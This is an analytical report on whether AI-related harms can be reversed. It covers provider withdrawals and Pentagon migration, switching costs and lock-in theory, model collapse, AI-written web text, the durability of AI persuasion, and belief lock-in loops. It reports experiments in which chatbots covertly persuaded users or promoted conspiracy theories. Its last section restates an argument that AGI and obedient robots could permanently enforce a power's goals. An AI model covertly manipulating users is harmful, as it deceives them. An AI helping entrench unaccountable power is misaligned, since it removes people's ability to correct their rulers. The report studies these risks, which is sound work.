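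Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse the ban because it disarmed defenders, while the Chinese company Zhipu filled the gap with its own model. If thieves had got into a hospital's records through a flaw that Fable 5 would have found, restoring the model wouldn't have made the records private again. While the order stood, foreign customers, unlike American ones, couldn't have bought back access at any price. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reports that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed at how easily American rules could cut off their projects.

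A business can protect itself by keeping a second model tested and ready. If the insurer loses 10,000 for each working day without AI, a prepared switch that takes one day instead of fifteen saves it 140,000. Keeping the second model ready at 20,000 a year is therefore worthwhile if the yearly chance of a sudden withdrawal is above about one in seven.

Anthropic's customers didn't leave in large numbers. Its revenue in the three months after the models returned was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But growth had slowed. Combined with Kahn's figure of $16.28 billion for the first half of the year, these numbers imply that revenue grew by nearly 150% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to disappointing models, a strong competitor and worries about how long Anthropic keeps Fable users'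 data. The withdrawal may also have contributed, but sales figures don't show how much of the slowdown it caused.

### How the Pentagon left

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon planned to phase out Claude by the end of August.

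By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, Fortune (2026) reported. It was also testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September officials expected to finish moving the classified work by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon finished removing Claude more than a month after the deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

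They were late because Claude was part of several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of a BBC report. One was Maven Smart System, a data platform run by Palantir, where Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence. The first two-thirds of the work took the Pentagon about three and a half months, and the last third took about as long. A forecast made in June from the early pace would have put the finish in early August, two months too soon. Customers tend to move the easy tasks first, so the pace of the first half of a migration is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

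Seven months is a long time for a department that could order its staff to switch and had other suppliers competing to replace Claude. But the dependence was slow to reverse rather than permanent, even for one of the largest and most complicated customers in the world. The dates don't show how much the move cost or whether the replacements work as well.

A federal court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label in September, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. If it won and the label were removed, Claude wouldn't automatically return to the systems it had been removed from, and restoring it would mean paying to switch a second time. This is a mild form of hysteresis. The political obstacle may be larger than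 the technical one, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has described the removal as "forever".

The Pentagon also learned from relying so heavily on one supplier. It announced in June that it would no longer be "single-threaded", meaning that it would use several providers at once. This costs more in testing and training but makes it cheaper to leave any one of them.

### A model its maker can't take back

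On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that removing them later would take years. Their examples, reported in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

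"Years" is a long estimate for any single company to replace its model. The Pentagon took seven months. Companies can switch at the same time, so a thousand of them needn't take much longer than the slowest one. The software for running one downloaded model can often run another. A company that has further trained a Chinese model on its own data would have to repeat that training, but it would still have the data.

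The estimate is more plausible for the whole economy. Anthropic knows who its customers are and can disconnect them, but no one has a complete list of who has downloaded a model. A company may be using one unknowingly, inside a product it bought. Congress also has to make the removal happen. In 2020 it told small telephone companies to replace equipment made by the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, but it didn't provide enough money until December 2024. Removing software should be quicker because it doesn't require physical work on towers, but it could easily drag on in the same way if the ban had no deadline or funding.

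The chairs' warning would be easier to check if they specified who would have to replace the Chinese models and what would count as complete replacement. For example, a few trial replacements could refute the claim that federal contractors could not replace Chinese models in their main products within two years. If complete replacement instead meant that no Chinese model remained on any American computer, nobody could ever confirm it.

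A maker can't withdraw a downloaded model, which also protects the user. A company that runs one on its own computers depends less on the supplier than a customer who rents access does, and in June 2026 it had no reason to fear an order like the one Anthropic received. But its government can still forbid it to use the model, and if the model has a hidden flaw, the maker can't force a repair on everyone who has a copy.

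### When everyone leaves at once

A rival can easily take on one insurer as a customer, but it may not have room for all of a large provider's customers at once. For example, suppose one provider handles 40% of all AI work, and its competitors handle the other 60% and could increase their output by a tenth. They could then absorb another 6% of all AI work. If the large provider closed suddenly, only about one in seven of its customers could move straight away. The others would have to outbid them, use AI less, or wait. Each customer may correctly estimate what it would cost to switch alone, but the sum of those estimates would badly understate the cost of everyone switching at once.

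How long the shortage lasted would depend on what had gone wrong. Anthropic runs its models largely in data centres that belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, as Kahn describes. If a court closed Anthropic, the machines in them would still exist. Rivals could rent them once lawyers had dealt with the existing agreements and engineers had installed other models, which might take weeks or months. If the machines themselves were lost to a war or a long power failure, building new ones would take years.

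The shortage would also last longer if the same cause affected every provider. An export ban on all advanced American models would leave a foreign hospital to choose between weaker models and no AI. If it went without AI, its recovery would depend on whether its staff had kept the skills to work that way.

### The keyboard argument

Economists have argued for forty years about whether markets can get stuck with an inferior technology. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) used the QWERTY keyboard as his example. Early typists learned the layout, so employers bought QWERTY machines, which led the next typists to learn it too. He argued that this kept out the Dvorak layout, patented in 1936, even though its supporters had evidence that people typed faster on it. One reason he gave was the "quasi-irreversibility" of what people had invested in learning to type. The investment was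 only partly irreversible because typists can retrain, but each would have to pay for retraining while most keyboards remained QWERTY.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, turned the idea into mathematics. Customers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but everyone also gains an amount *r* from each earlier customer who made the same choice. Someone who prefers B by an amount *d* will choose A anyway if

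*r*(*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>) > *d*

where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers who have already chosen each. If *r* is 1 and *d* is 10, then as soon as A leads by 11 customers, everyone who arrives later chooses A and the lead only grows. A lucky run of early orders can decide the market, and the winner may be the technology that would have served people less well if everyone had adopted it.

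Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor, and that Dvorak had probably been involved in the US Navy trial that favoured it. In a more careful government study in 1956, retraining typists on Dvorak had no advantage over giving them more practice on QWERTY. Their broader objection was that people can profit by correcting a costly mistake. If a better keyboard saved employers more than the cost of retraining, an employer could retrain its typists and keep the difference, or a manufacturer could include free lessons with its machines. If it saved less, keeping the old keyboard would not be a mistake.

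A rival that can save the insurer 120,000 a year for two years creates 240,000 of value, so it could pay the entire 200,000 switching cost and leave 40,000 to share. The argument is weaker if the gain depends on many customers moving together, because a rival would have to pay them all before it earned anything.

David's and Arthur's theory predicts that an early leader in AI will keep its customers even after a clearly better model appears, because other companies have built tools for the leader's model and workers have learned how to work with it. Liebowitz and Margolis's theory predicts that challengers will attract customers with discounts, free help and tools that import their data, and will take market share when the gain from switching is large enough.

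So far, their prediction fits AI providers better. OpenAI started with a large lead in business customers, but Anthropic passed it in April 2026, according to Ramp payments data reported by Axios. The data show that an early lead didn't shut out a later rival, though they don't prove that anyone left OpenAI, since a business can pay both companies. The value of *r* is also probably lower for AI models than for keyboards. A typist needed the same layout as her next employer, while an insurer can use a different model from every other insurer and can give either company's model most of its instructions in plain English. A stronger test would be whether most customers stayed with their provider even after a rival had offered savings well above the switching cost for several years.

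The lock-in theory may be more useful for understanding AI use in general. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) extends Arthur's argument from products to habits. In Hila's model, each person gains by handing work to AI without careful checking, but when everyone does so, the quality of shared knowledge falls and they are all worse off. The profit that Liebowitz and Margolis describe is missing here, because someone who goes back to checking everything bears the whole burden herself, while most of the benefit goes to others, and no company can easily sell it to them. Still, Hila treats these states as stable only until conditions change enough, and thinks that shared standards and rules within institutions could shift people out of them, so they are a form of lock-in but not strictly irreversible.

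### Rules that lower the cost

The European Union's Data Act is meant to make it easier and cheaper to leave a cloud computing provider. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. A customer can leave with at most two months' notice, and the old provider normally has 30 days to help with the move, or up to seven months if it can show that a quicker move is technically impossible. Providers may charge no more for switching than it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all.

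The Act defines cloud services broadly enough to include many AI models that companies rent over the internet, though lawyers may dispute individual cases. A customer has a right to take away the data it put in and the data its use of the service produced, but not the provider's trade secrets. So it could probably take its old conversations with an AI assistant, but perhaps not the profile the provider compiled from them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a similar right to the personal data they have supplied. Dorri and Zwick expect such rights to reduce the harm that comes from a provider's superior memory.

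For the insurer, free data transfer would cut 10,000 from a bill of 200,000, and easier export might save part of the 20,000 for stored memory. The insurer would still have to rewrite its prompts, repeat its tests and retrain its staff, which together cost 140,000. The Act also doesn't clearly forbid a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Two months' notice would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic itself got no warning.

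The insurer can reduce the larger costs itself. Its staff could keep a few hundred old claims with the correct replies, and its engineers could put a layer of software between the model and everything else, so that switching models means changing one connection instead of fifty. If these measures halved the cost of rewriting and retesting, they would save 55,000 on every switch. They would also let the insurer find out within days whether a rival's model could do the work, without leaving its current provider.

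## Can information degraded by AI be restored?

The insurer's file of old claims is a fair test of a new model only if the insurer knows which replies its own staff wrote. If AI has drafted half of the replies for three years and nobody labelled the drafts, the file is a polluted collection, in which good and unreliable records are mixed but could in principle be sorted. If a clerk deleted the staff's replies, or the staff never wrote any, the insurer has lost a source, and sorting cannot recover it. If the staff have stopped writing replies, production has weakened, so the insurer still has their old replies but gets no new ones. Warnings that AI is degrading public information often cover all of these losses, although the remedies have little in common.

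### How much of the web is AI text?

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied large parts of the web since 2008. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 11.6% on the sites that other important sites link to most, such as Wikimedia and the European Union, and 27.5% on the least connected, which include small businesses and personal pages. On American government sites, it was 5.8%.

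The Pew Research Center's estimate is much lower. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues put the figure for pages only in English at 33%. Both teams used the same detection program, but Visokay and colleagues added a second one, corrected for the errors of both, and left out pages with very little text. Both teams found a steep rise in AI authorship, but its level is still uncertain because these two careful estimates differ threefold.

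AI's share of new pages is higher. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. But according to the Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the dated pages may not be typical. Graphite, a search marketing firm, estimated that 49.9% of new English-language articles in early 2026 were mainly written by AI, Search Engine Journal reports.

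None of these figures measures how much of the text is wrong. For example, a dentist who uses AI to tidy up the page listing her opening hours adds to the 24% without misinforming anyone.

### Model collapse

The best-known claim that this pollution is permanent concerns AI models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, wrote that training indiscriminately on AI output causes "irreversible defects" in the resulting models. They trained a model on human text, used it to generate a new dataset, trained a second model on that, and repeated the process. Each dataset is finite, so some rare material is missing from it by chance, and the next model can't learn it. Each model also fits its data imperfectly, and the errors build up. The models first lose rare material, and later their output becomes narrow and bears little resemblance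 to the original text.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on a set of Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text generated by the model before it. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with church architecture, while the model nine generations later listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round of training, performance fell only slightly.

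A simpler case shows the mechanism. A researcher measures the heights of *n* people and fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, by calculating their mean and their variance, which describes how spread out they are. She throws the measurements away, draws *n* imaginary people from the curve, fits a new curve to them, and repeats. A sample varies slightly less around its own mean than around the true mean, so the expected variance is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true value, as Turgeman and Tirer note in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026). After *k* rounds,

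expected variance = original variance × ((*n* − 1)/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *n* = 100, each round removes 1% of the remaining variance, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds. If the heights started with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, about 1 person in 740 was taller than two metres. With the same mean and 37% of the variance, about 1 in 3 million would be.

A typical run does worse than this average, because a few runs in which the variance stays high pull the average up. Half of all runs end with less than about 13% of the original variance. The researcher could remove the bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when she calculates the variance. The expected variance would then stay constant, but only because increasingly rare runs with an enormous spread would keep the average up. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally,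 2024) shows that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run, though slowly, over roughly *n* rounds. With a million people instead of 100, a hundred rounds of the original procedure would remove only 0.01% of the expected variance.

If the researcher kept her first list of heights, she can undo the damage in minutes by fitting the curve to it again. If she lost the list, she can measure more people. Her loss is irreversible only if she can do neither, since she couldn't work out from her last hundred imaginary people how many tall ones there used to be. "Irreversible defects" is therefore a fair description of the damaged models, but it doesn't mean that nobody can train good ones. Shumailov and colleagues recommend preserving access to the original data and to new human text.

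### Adding AI text instead of replacing human text

Companies that train models don't delete the old web each time. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if each round's AI output joins the earlier data instead of replacing it. They worked out the answer for linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. Each round adds *T* data points with random noise of variance *σ*², and the inputs are independent with equal variance. The error after *k* rounds is

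replacing: *σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *k*

adding: *σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With 10 inputs and 111 data points a round, the first model's error is 0.1*σ*². After 100 rounds it is 10*σ*² if new data replace the old, but only 0.16*σ*² if they accumulate. Accumulation limits the error because the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the collection at that point, so their noise adds only 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to a wider family of statistical models.

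Even if the error stays bounded, it can be 64% higher than the first model's, and *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulating data alone can't improve performance from round to round. Rare material can also disappear while average quality still looks good. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, small language models trained on accumulated stories got no worse, but a model that generated faces gradually stopped producing details such as glasses, even though the original photographs were still in its training data.

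### What happens in a realistic mixture?

People keep publishing new text on the web, and nobody reliably labels which pages came from AI. Turgeman and Tirer study a simple version of this situation, in which the data follow a bell curve. They prove that the estimates converge on the truth as long as some fixed share of each round's new batch is real, however small. If the batches are of equal size, the real share can shrink towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. A share that halves every time the number of rounds doubles shrinks too fast.

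If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimated mean converges at the same rate as with purely real data, up to a constant factor. Above half, it converges more slowly. In the model, halving the squared error requires roughly doubling the number of rounds when the synthetic share is below half, but multiplying it by about 32 when the share is 90%. The relevant share is that of new text rather than of the whole web. If AI writes between a third and a half of new English text, as Pew's and Graphite's estimates suggest, the share is not far below the point where learning would slow. The threshold may be different for real models, though, because a language is far more complex than a bell curve.

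Other researchers have reached a more pessimistic result, called "strong model collapse". According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a synthetic share as low as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the effect as an error floor that more data can't remove. This result is compatible with Turgeman and Tirer's because the two assume different sources of synthetic data. If the source always makes the same mistake, more data repeats it. In Turgeman and Tirer's process, each round's synthetic data comes from the latest model, which fresh real data keeps correcting.

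Some of the disagreement is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Two teams disagreed about whether the same graph, in which error doubled and then levelled off, showed collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues think AI text is unlikely to make future models useless, but they expect some rare material to disappear.

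Companies also generate training text on purpose, and the evidence on this practice is fairly good. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large datasets, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Models trained only on AI-written textbooks did noticeably worse. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) also found that mixtures beat purely synthetic text. So AI text in a training set doesn't by itself ruin a model. But Kang and colleagues tested only one round of generating text and training on it, and nobody yet knows how much rare knowledge would disappear over ten.

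### What a dated archive can restore

A page that Common Crawl copied in 2020 is very unlikely to contain AI text, even if the live page has changed since. The date therefore separates clean text from suspect text without any need to judge the style. Visokay and colleagues use early copies this way to measure how often detectors wrongly flag human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies already hold text from before AI writing became widespread. For anything written before late 2022, reversing much of the pollution costs little more than keeping the old copies and using them instead of the new ones.

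Restoring information from web archives works only for pages that somebody copied. The Pew Research Center warns that Common Crawl probably contains too few pages from sites that require payment or a login. Paris et al. (2026) add in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filtering can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

An archive also has no information about anything that happened after it was made. A medical student could learn anatomy from a copy of the web made in November 2022, but not the side effects of a drug approved in 2024. Likewise, the researcher's first list of heights shows only how tall people were when she measured them. If the next generation is taller, she will have to measure again.

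### What it costs to sort newer text

For text written since 2022, someone has to work out whether it came from a person or an AI. Suppose a library holds a million recent pages, 24% of them with AI text, and has a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Filtering removes 216,000 pages with AI text and only 7,600 without, which lowers the share of pages with AI text from 24% to about 3%.

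Filtering works much worse in some languages. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the AI text in languages other than English. At that rate, and with the same 1% false alarm rate, filtering would reduce the AI share of non-English pages from 17% to about 15%. The human pages that a filter wrongly removes may also be the unusual ones, in which case filtering would erase some of the same rare material as model collapse. Mistakes can also hurt individual writers. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it, although the author denies using AI.

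Ordinary quality filters can't replace a detector. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that some website owners use to feed nonsense to AI companies' crawlers. A reconstruction of the filters behind FineWeb, a public training dataset, let through 3% of the archived nonsense pages from one such tool. One page ended up in FineWeb itself, after a program that checks each page's language rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. Fluent text with a wrong date or dosage would be much harder to catch. The study recommends checking whether the content is correct or where it came from.

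Provenance marking, which means recording who or what produced a text when it is published, takes less time than tracing the text's origin later. If an archivist needs five minutes to trace the origin of a page, 100,000 pages take her about 8,300 hours, or around five years of full-time work. If writers spend ten seconds labelling each page on publication, labelling them all takes about 280 hours. But spammers have no reason to label their text honestly, so having trustworthy publishers sign what their staff write may work better than asking everyone to declare what AI wrote. A signature also shows only where a text came from, so a signed newspaper article can still be wrong. Neither archives nor signatures will help much if people stop trusting evidence altogether.

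### Records that nobody kept

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions. When it partnered with OpenAI in 2024, some users deleted or altered their old posts because they didn't want AI companies to train on the posts without consent, according to *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow* (2025). Copies of many older posts probably survive, because AI developers had already added material from Stack Overflow's parent network to training datasets. Deleting a post is strictly irreversible only if no copy exists and nobody can write an adequate replacement.

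A missing record is harder to notice than a damaged one. When a programmer solves a problem with a chatbot, the answer isn't posted publicly for others to find. That loss is practically irreversible for the public, but the AI company may have a log of the conversation and could publish the answer if the programmer agreed. If a reporter relies on an AI summary instead of interviewing a witness, and the witness then dies, no log contains what the witness would have said.

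### Would the contributors come back?

Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to earlier research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that basic questions about the programming language Python fell from 33.5% of the total before the release to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Because these are shares, the number of advanced questions rose only if the total stayed above 28% of its old level. Han and colleagues also cite studies showing that participation in Wikipedia has declined, but give no figure.

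The decline isn't universal. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in the discussion groups it examined, although it cites another study that found an 8.3% fall in Reddit's advice groups.

Losing basic programming questions does little harm where good answers already exist. A beginner can still read a 2012 explanation of loops. The harm is greater for new software, because nobody has yet written the explanations that people and future models would learn from.

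If chatbots became less useful to contributors, their return would depend partly on whether communities show hysteresis, meaning that a community that has shrunk stays small after the cause has gone. For example, a forum might need 500 volunteers to answer most questions within a day. With fewer, people would stop asking questions, and volunteers would leave because there was little worth answering. If the chatbots disappeared after the forum had shrunk from 2,000 volunteers to 800, it would recover, but at 300 it would keep shrinking unless someone paid another 200 people to answer questions until the volunteers came back.

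Some evidence suggests that people still ask each other when AI can't help them. OpenAI's programming interface was new when ChatGPT appeared, so models had little training data about it. Han and colleagues found that the share of Stack Overflow's Python questions about it rose almost 19-fold. *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow* reports that the number of people discussing it also grew between 2021 and early 2025. This suggests that Stack Overflow could still attract questions two years after ChatGPT's release. But interest in the interface was growing everywhere, so the rise doesn't show that people who had left came back.

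In the summer of 2023, many Reddit groups restricted posting to protest new charges for access to the site's data. The gap in activity between groups people used for information and comparison groups jumped by about 40%, then fell back. The fall is consistent with people returning once they could post again, but a closure of a few weeks is weak evidence of what happens after years of decline. The gap widened again in early 2024.

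Recovery probably becomes harder with time. Newer users have left Stack Overflow in the largest numbers, while experienced contributors have tended to stay, so the site still has people who can answer questions. But if a tenth of the experienced contributors leave each year and no newcomers replace them, only about a third will remain after ten years.

A real test would require researchers to observe what happens when the cause goes away. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 didn't provide one, because programmers could turn to other models. New software is more promising, since models know little about it at first. Researchers could pick new tools that chatbots handle equally badly, some from fields with a lively forum and others from fields whose forum has nearly emptied. They could then count the questions per thousand users of each tool over several years. If people asked and answered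 questions in the lively forums but not in the nearly empty ones, and the difference didn't narrow, that would be evidence of hysteresis. If the nearly empty forums gradually filled up, the recovery was only slow. Researchers should start soon, because models that can read a new tool's documentation on the day of its release leave fewer questions for people to ask each other.

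## Could AI fix values or power in place for good?

An emptied forum can fill up again if people still want answers from each other and are free to ask. Changes that AI makes to values or political power may be harder to reverse, because people whose values have changed may not want to go back, and people who have lost power can't remove their rulers even if they want to. Warnings of this kind range from shifted opinions about a tax to a world government that lasts for millions of years, and there is less evidence for the more permanent changes.

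### How long does a changed opinion last?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can covertly change its users' minds. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

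Those figures measure how far opinions moved, not how long the change lasted. The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed a British policy by text with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes. The AI moved opinions further than any group of human persuaders did, including champion debaters who had spent hours preparing. Five to ten months later, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

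An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 14%. The two studies used different AI models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears within weeks while a small part fades much more slowly. Nobody has followed people long enough to know whether that part ever disappears.

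Some shifts may not fade so quickly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people discussed moral questions with a chatbot that tried to change their judgements. On the study's index, their ratings moved in the chatbot's direction by about 9% immediately afterwards and 16% two weeks later, compared with −2% and 3% with a neutral chatbot. However, the study was very small, and the two-week difference was only just statistically significant. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports effects that lasted up to 21 days, but the AI only made people less confident in their beliefs, even when the researchers had instructed it to make them more confident, which fits poorly with the idea that chatbots entrench opinions. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that nearly all experiments measure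 opinions immediately after the conversation, so more follow-ups would help.

A false belief can also be corrected deliberately. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When an AI without safeguards argued for the theory, belief in it rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these people that the AI had misled them, and the AI rebutted its own false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

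The experiment shows that a correction can undo the damage quickly and with little effort, but the conditions were ideal. The correction came immediately, from a source that knew exactly which claims were false, and the participants stayed to hear it. A government that had spread the theory would have no reason to correct it, and the people who believed it might not listen to anyone else.

Outside experiments, AI also has trouble getting people to listen. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that sent voters text messages from a chatbot. Only 1.7% of them replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 out of every 100,000 voters. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising but did worse than the polls had predicted. Polls can be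 wrong for many reasons, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest a large effect.

Even a small shift in opinion that fades within months can have lasting results if a vote takes place in the meantime. One percentage point can decide a close referendum, and the new law stays in force after voters return to their old opinions. They can usually repeal it, but only if they still have the power to do so.

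Repeated persuasion could also keep a change of opinion from fading. Suppose a conversation moves someone's view by 10 points and 40% of that shift remains a month later. If she has one every month and each adds another 10 points, the total shift levels off at about 17 points just after each conversation. It fades once the conversations stop, so a lasting change would require persuasion that continues indefinitely.

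### When a chatbot learns from its users

A chatbot that people consult every day might entrench their beliefs, especially if it also learns from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns people's beliefs from their data, repeats those beliefs back to them, and then learns from their data again. People treat the model's answers as independent evidence even though the answers partly repeat what they said, so everyone becomes more confident without learning anything new.

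Their mathematical model can be pictured as a town where *n* people want to know the average temperature. Each takes a reading every day from her own slightly unreliable thermometer. She also asks a chatbot, which combines everyone's latest estimates. The chatbot counts each person's stated confidence at a fraction *a* of its face value, and each person counts the chatbot's at a fraction *h*. A piece of evidence that goes from the chatbot to the people and back returns with its weight multiplied by

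*n* × *a* × *h*

The town eventually finds the true temperature if this product is 1 or less, but settles with certainty on a wrong one if it is above 1. With 100 people and both fractions at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so the weight of the same evidence grows by 21% with every round trip. After 50 round trips, the first day's readings carry almost 14,000 times their original weight. New readings never outweigh the early ones, so chance errors in the first few days determine which temperature the town settles on.

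The result depends heavily on how the chatbot combines opinions. With 100 people, the fractions need only be slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues consider this a weak condition, but add that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the chatbot gave each of its *n* users a weight of 1/*n*, the product would be *h*, and the town would go wrong only if people trusted the chatbot more than themselves.

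Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as "irreversible" entrenchment, but in their model a fall in trust can reverse it. New evidence alone can't, because people keep reading their thermometers throughout and lock-in persists anyway. If people in the example halved the weight they give the chatbot, the product would drop to 0.605, and about 19 round trips would undo the growth of the previous 50. The model also has no hysteresis, since the town starts to recover as soon as the product falls below the level at which the town first went wrong.

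The town can also still correct its mistake. Each person's average of her own thermometer readings keeps getting closer to the true temperature even while the town's shared belief is wrong, so anyone who compared the two would eventually notice the gap. But she has little reason to compare them, because her neighbours and the chatbot all agree with her. For values, there may be no equivalent of a thermometer. A society that had come to accept cruelty to some group would need people who still objected, or the group itself, to point out the mistake.

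Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents that stood in for people. The agents held opinions about questions such as whether population decline is good, and they repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that summarised what they all believed. On all four topics, the group moved towards one extreme. This shows that the loop can make language models converge, but the simulation included nothing to make their opinions diverge again. Qiu and colleagues leave the effect of giving the agents new evidence to future work.

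Their real-world data come from about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to fall faster, or rise more slowly, when the site switched to newer versions. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Users might also have started bringing different tasks to the new versions. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence. It concerns what people typed rather than what they believed, and it doesn't show whether variety would return if people stopped using the models.

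A better test of permanence would randomly assign people to a chatbot that learns from them or to one that doesn't, then take both away and measure how quickly the first group's opinions spread out again. Until someone runs this test, the hypothesis supports the claim that opinions could converge and stay that way for as long as people trust the model, but not that people could never escape this convergence.

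### A constitution that enforces itself

People can't stop obeying a government as easily as they can stop trusting a chatbot. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), could let a government preserve and enforce a set of goals for an extremely long time. The philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought.

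MacAskill asks readers to imagine a single dominant power, such as a country, a company or a world government, that wants its constitution to last indefinitely. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. The power also builds military and police robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from making robots that don't. It stores copies of the AGI in many places. As the working copies learn and change, it regularly reloads an original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

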